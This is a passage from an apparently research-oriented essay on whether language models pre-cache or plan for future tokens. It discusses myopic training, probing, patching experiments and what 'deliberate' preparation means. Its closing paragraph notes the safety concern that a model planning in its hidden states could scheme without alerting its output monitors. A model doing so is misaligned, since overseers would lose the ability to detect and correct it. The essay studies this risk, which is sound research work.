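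In Othello, two ways of measuring why a model learned a feature seem to disagree. Influence accounting attributed a small share of the representation of useless squares to the pre-cached part of the gradient. Yet probes recovered the board much less well from a myopic model than from an ordinary one, which suggests that later losses matter a good deal. The disagreement may arise partly because the "shared" part of the gradient includes some signal from later losses. The myopic run was also unstable, so its poor board representation may partly reflect failed training.

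Switching the later losses on or off partway through training would separate origin from upkeep. The experimenter could train four models from the same random seed:

| Later losses in the first half | Later losses in the second half | What the model tests |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Ordinary training |
| Off | Off | Whether next-token losses are enough |
| On | Off | Whether the feature lasts without later losses |
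| Off | On | Whether later losses can add the feature afterwards |

If the feature persists in the third model, next-token losses may be maintaining it, or training may not have overwritten it yet. The experimenter could distinguish these by damaging the feature and continuing myopic training. If next-token losses maintain the feature, this training should restore it.

### Tasks that researchers choose because they need foresight

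Like most experiments in this field, the matched prompts have the weakness that researchers designed them to make preparation useful. Wu and colleagues built the sine task so that computing a value early would help. Maar and colleagues covered 23 models but only two kinds of task, rhyme and question answering. Hanna and Ameisen chose simple agreement tasks that models had probably been trained on, because models often do better on such tasks. For their couplets, they had a model write rhymes on 43 topics and kept 985 first lines.

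These are sensible choices for finding out whether models can prepare for later tokens, but they can't show how often models do so. *Where's the Plan?* used patching and found a causally active planning site at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B. That result comes from couplets, which have to rhyme. Most sentences don't have to end in a particular sound, so testing more models on couplets still wouldn't show how often models prepare for later tokens.

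Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed hidden states during chains of reasoning for signals about what would come later. Their main finding is that "precise planning is myopic". "Myopic" here means that the planning doesn't reach far ahead, not that gradients were blocked. Probes can miss information, but this finding gives no reason to expect the foresight found in couplets to be typical of longer reasoning.

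To measure how common preparation is, an experimenter could choose random positions in ordinary documents. For each position, a program would search for a change to an earlier word that barely affects the next-token probabilities but alters later predictions. Patching that position between the two versions would then show whether the model had stored anything there that affects those later predictions. Myopic retraining on similar documents would still be needed to find out why the model stored it.

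This would need a large sample. If the patch worked at 2% of positions, an experimenter would need about 3,000 positions to estimate that share to within half a percentage point, and more if many of them came from the same documents. The program would also fail to find a suitable change for some positions, and leaving these out without reporting how many there were would bring back the selection problem.

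### What "deliberate" adds

Researchers use "deliberate" and "intentional" in two senses, only one of which requires that preparing for later tokens worsen performance on the current one. Wu and colleagues' definition of pre-caching requires only that the model compute features for the future "even if they are irrelevant to the present". But their introduction asks whether models prepare "at the expense of degrading performance on the current position". *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* defines pre-caching as intentional help for later tokens that sacrifices performance on the current one.

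In the weaker sense, "deliberate" refers only to a path the gradient takes. Rofin and colleagues write that a transformer without pre-caching can't "deliberately" learn circuits such as induction heads, and their experiment changes only which losses train which computations. This sense is precise, and an experimenter can test it by blocking the path. It also includes preparation that doesn't make the next-token prediction any worse.

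The stronger sense adds a measurable quantity, the accuracy the model gives up on its current prediction. This is the trade-off janus and Oesterheld discussed. The two senses lead to different descriptions of GPT-2. Its myopia gap of 0.12 suggests that the gradient from later losses helps somewhat, while its local myopia bonus of 0.02 suggests that the model gives up very little current accuracy for that help.

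The difference matters for two applications that Wu and colleagues propose. One is to switch to a locally myopic model at especially important tokens, or near the end of a text, where later predictions matter less. This helps only if the ordinary model gives up accuracy at those tokens to prepare for later ones. GPT-2 gives up 0.02 on average, so switching would gain little.

The other proposal depends on the gradient path. Myopic models might be easier to interpret, because everything they compute at a position would be for predicting the next token. Circuit sharing weakens this argument, since a myopic model can still compute a feature at a position where that feature doesn't help predict the next token.

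Neither sense of "deliberate" determines whether a model is planning in the way that worries safety researchers. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model that plans inside its hidden states could scheme without alerting the people or systems that monitor its output. Such planning could happen without any pre-caching, as in the chess example. A model could also pre-cache when it isn't planning anything, as when it writes the record that an induction head reads.
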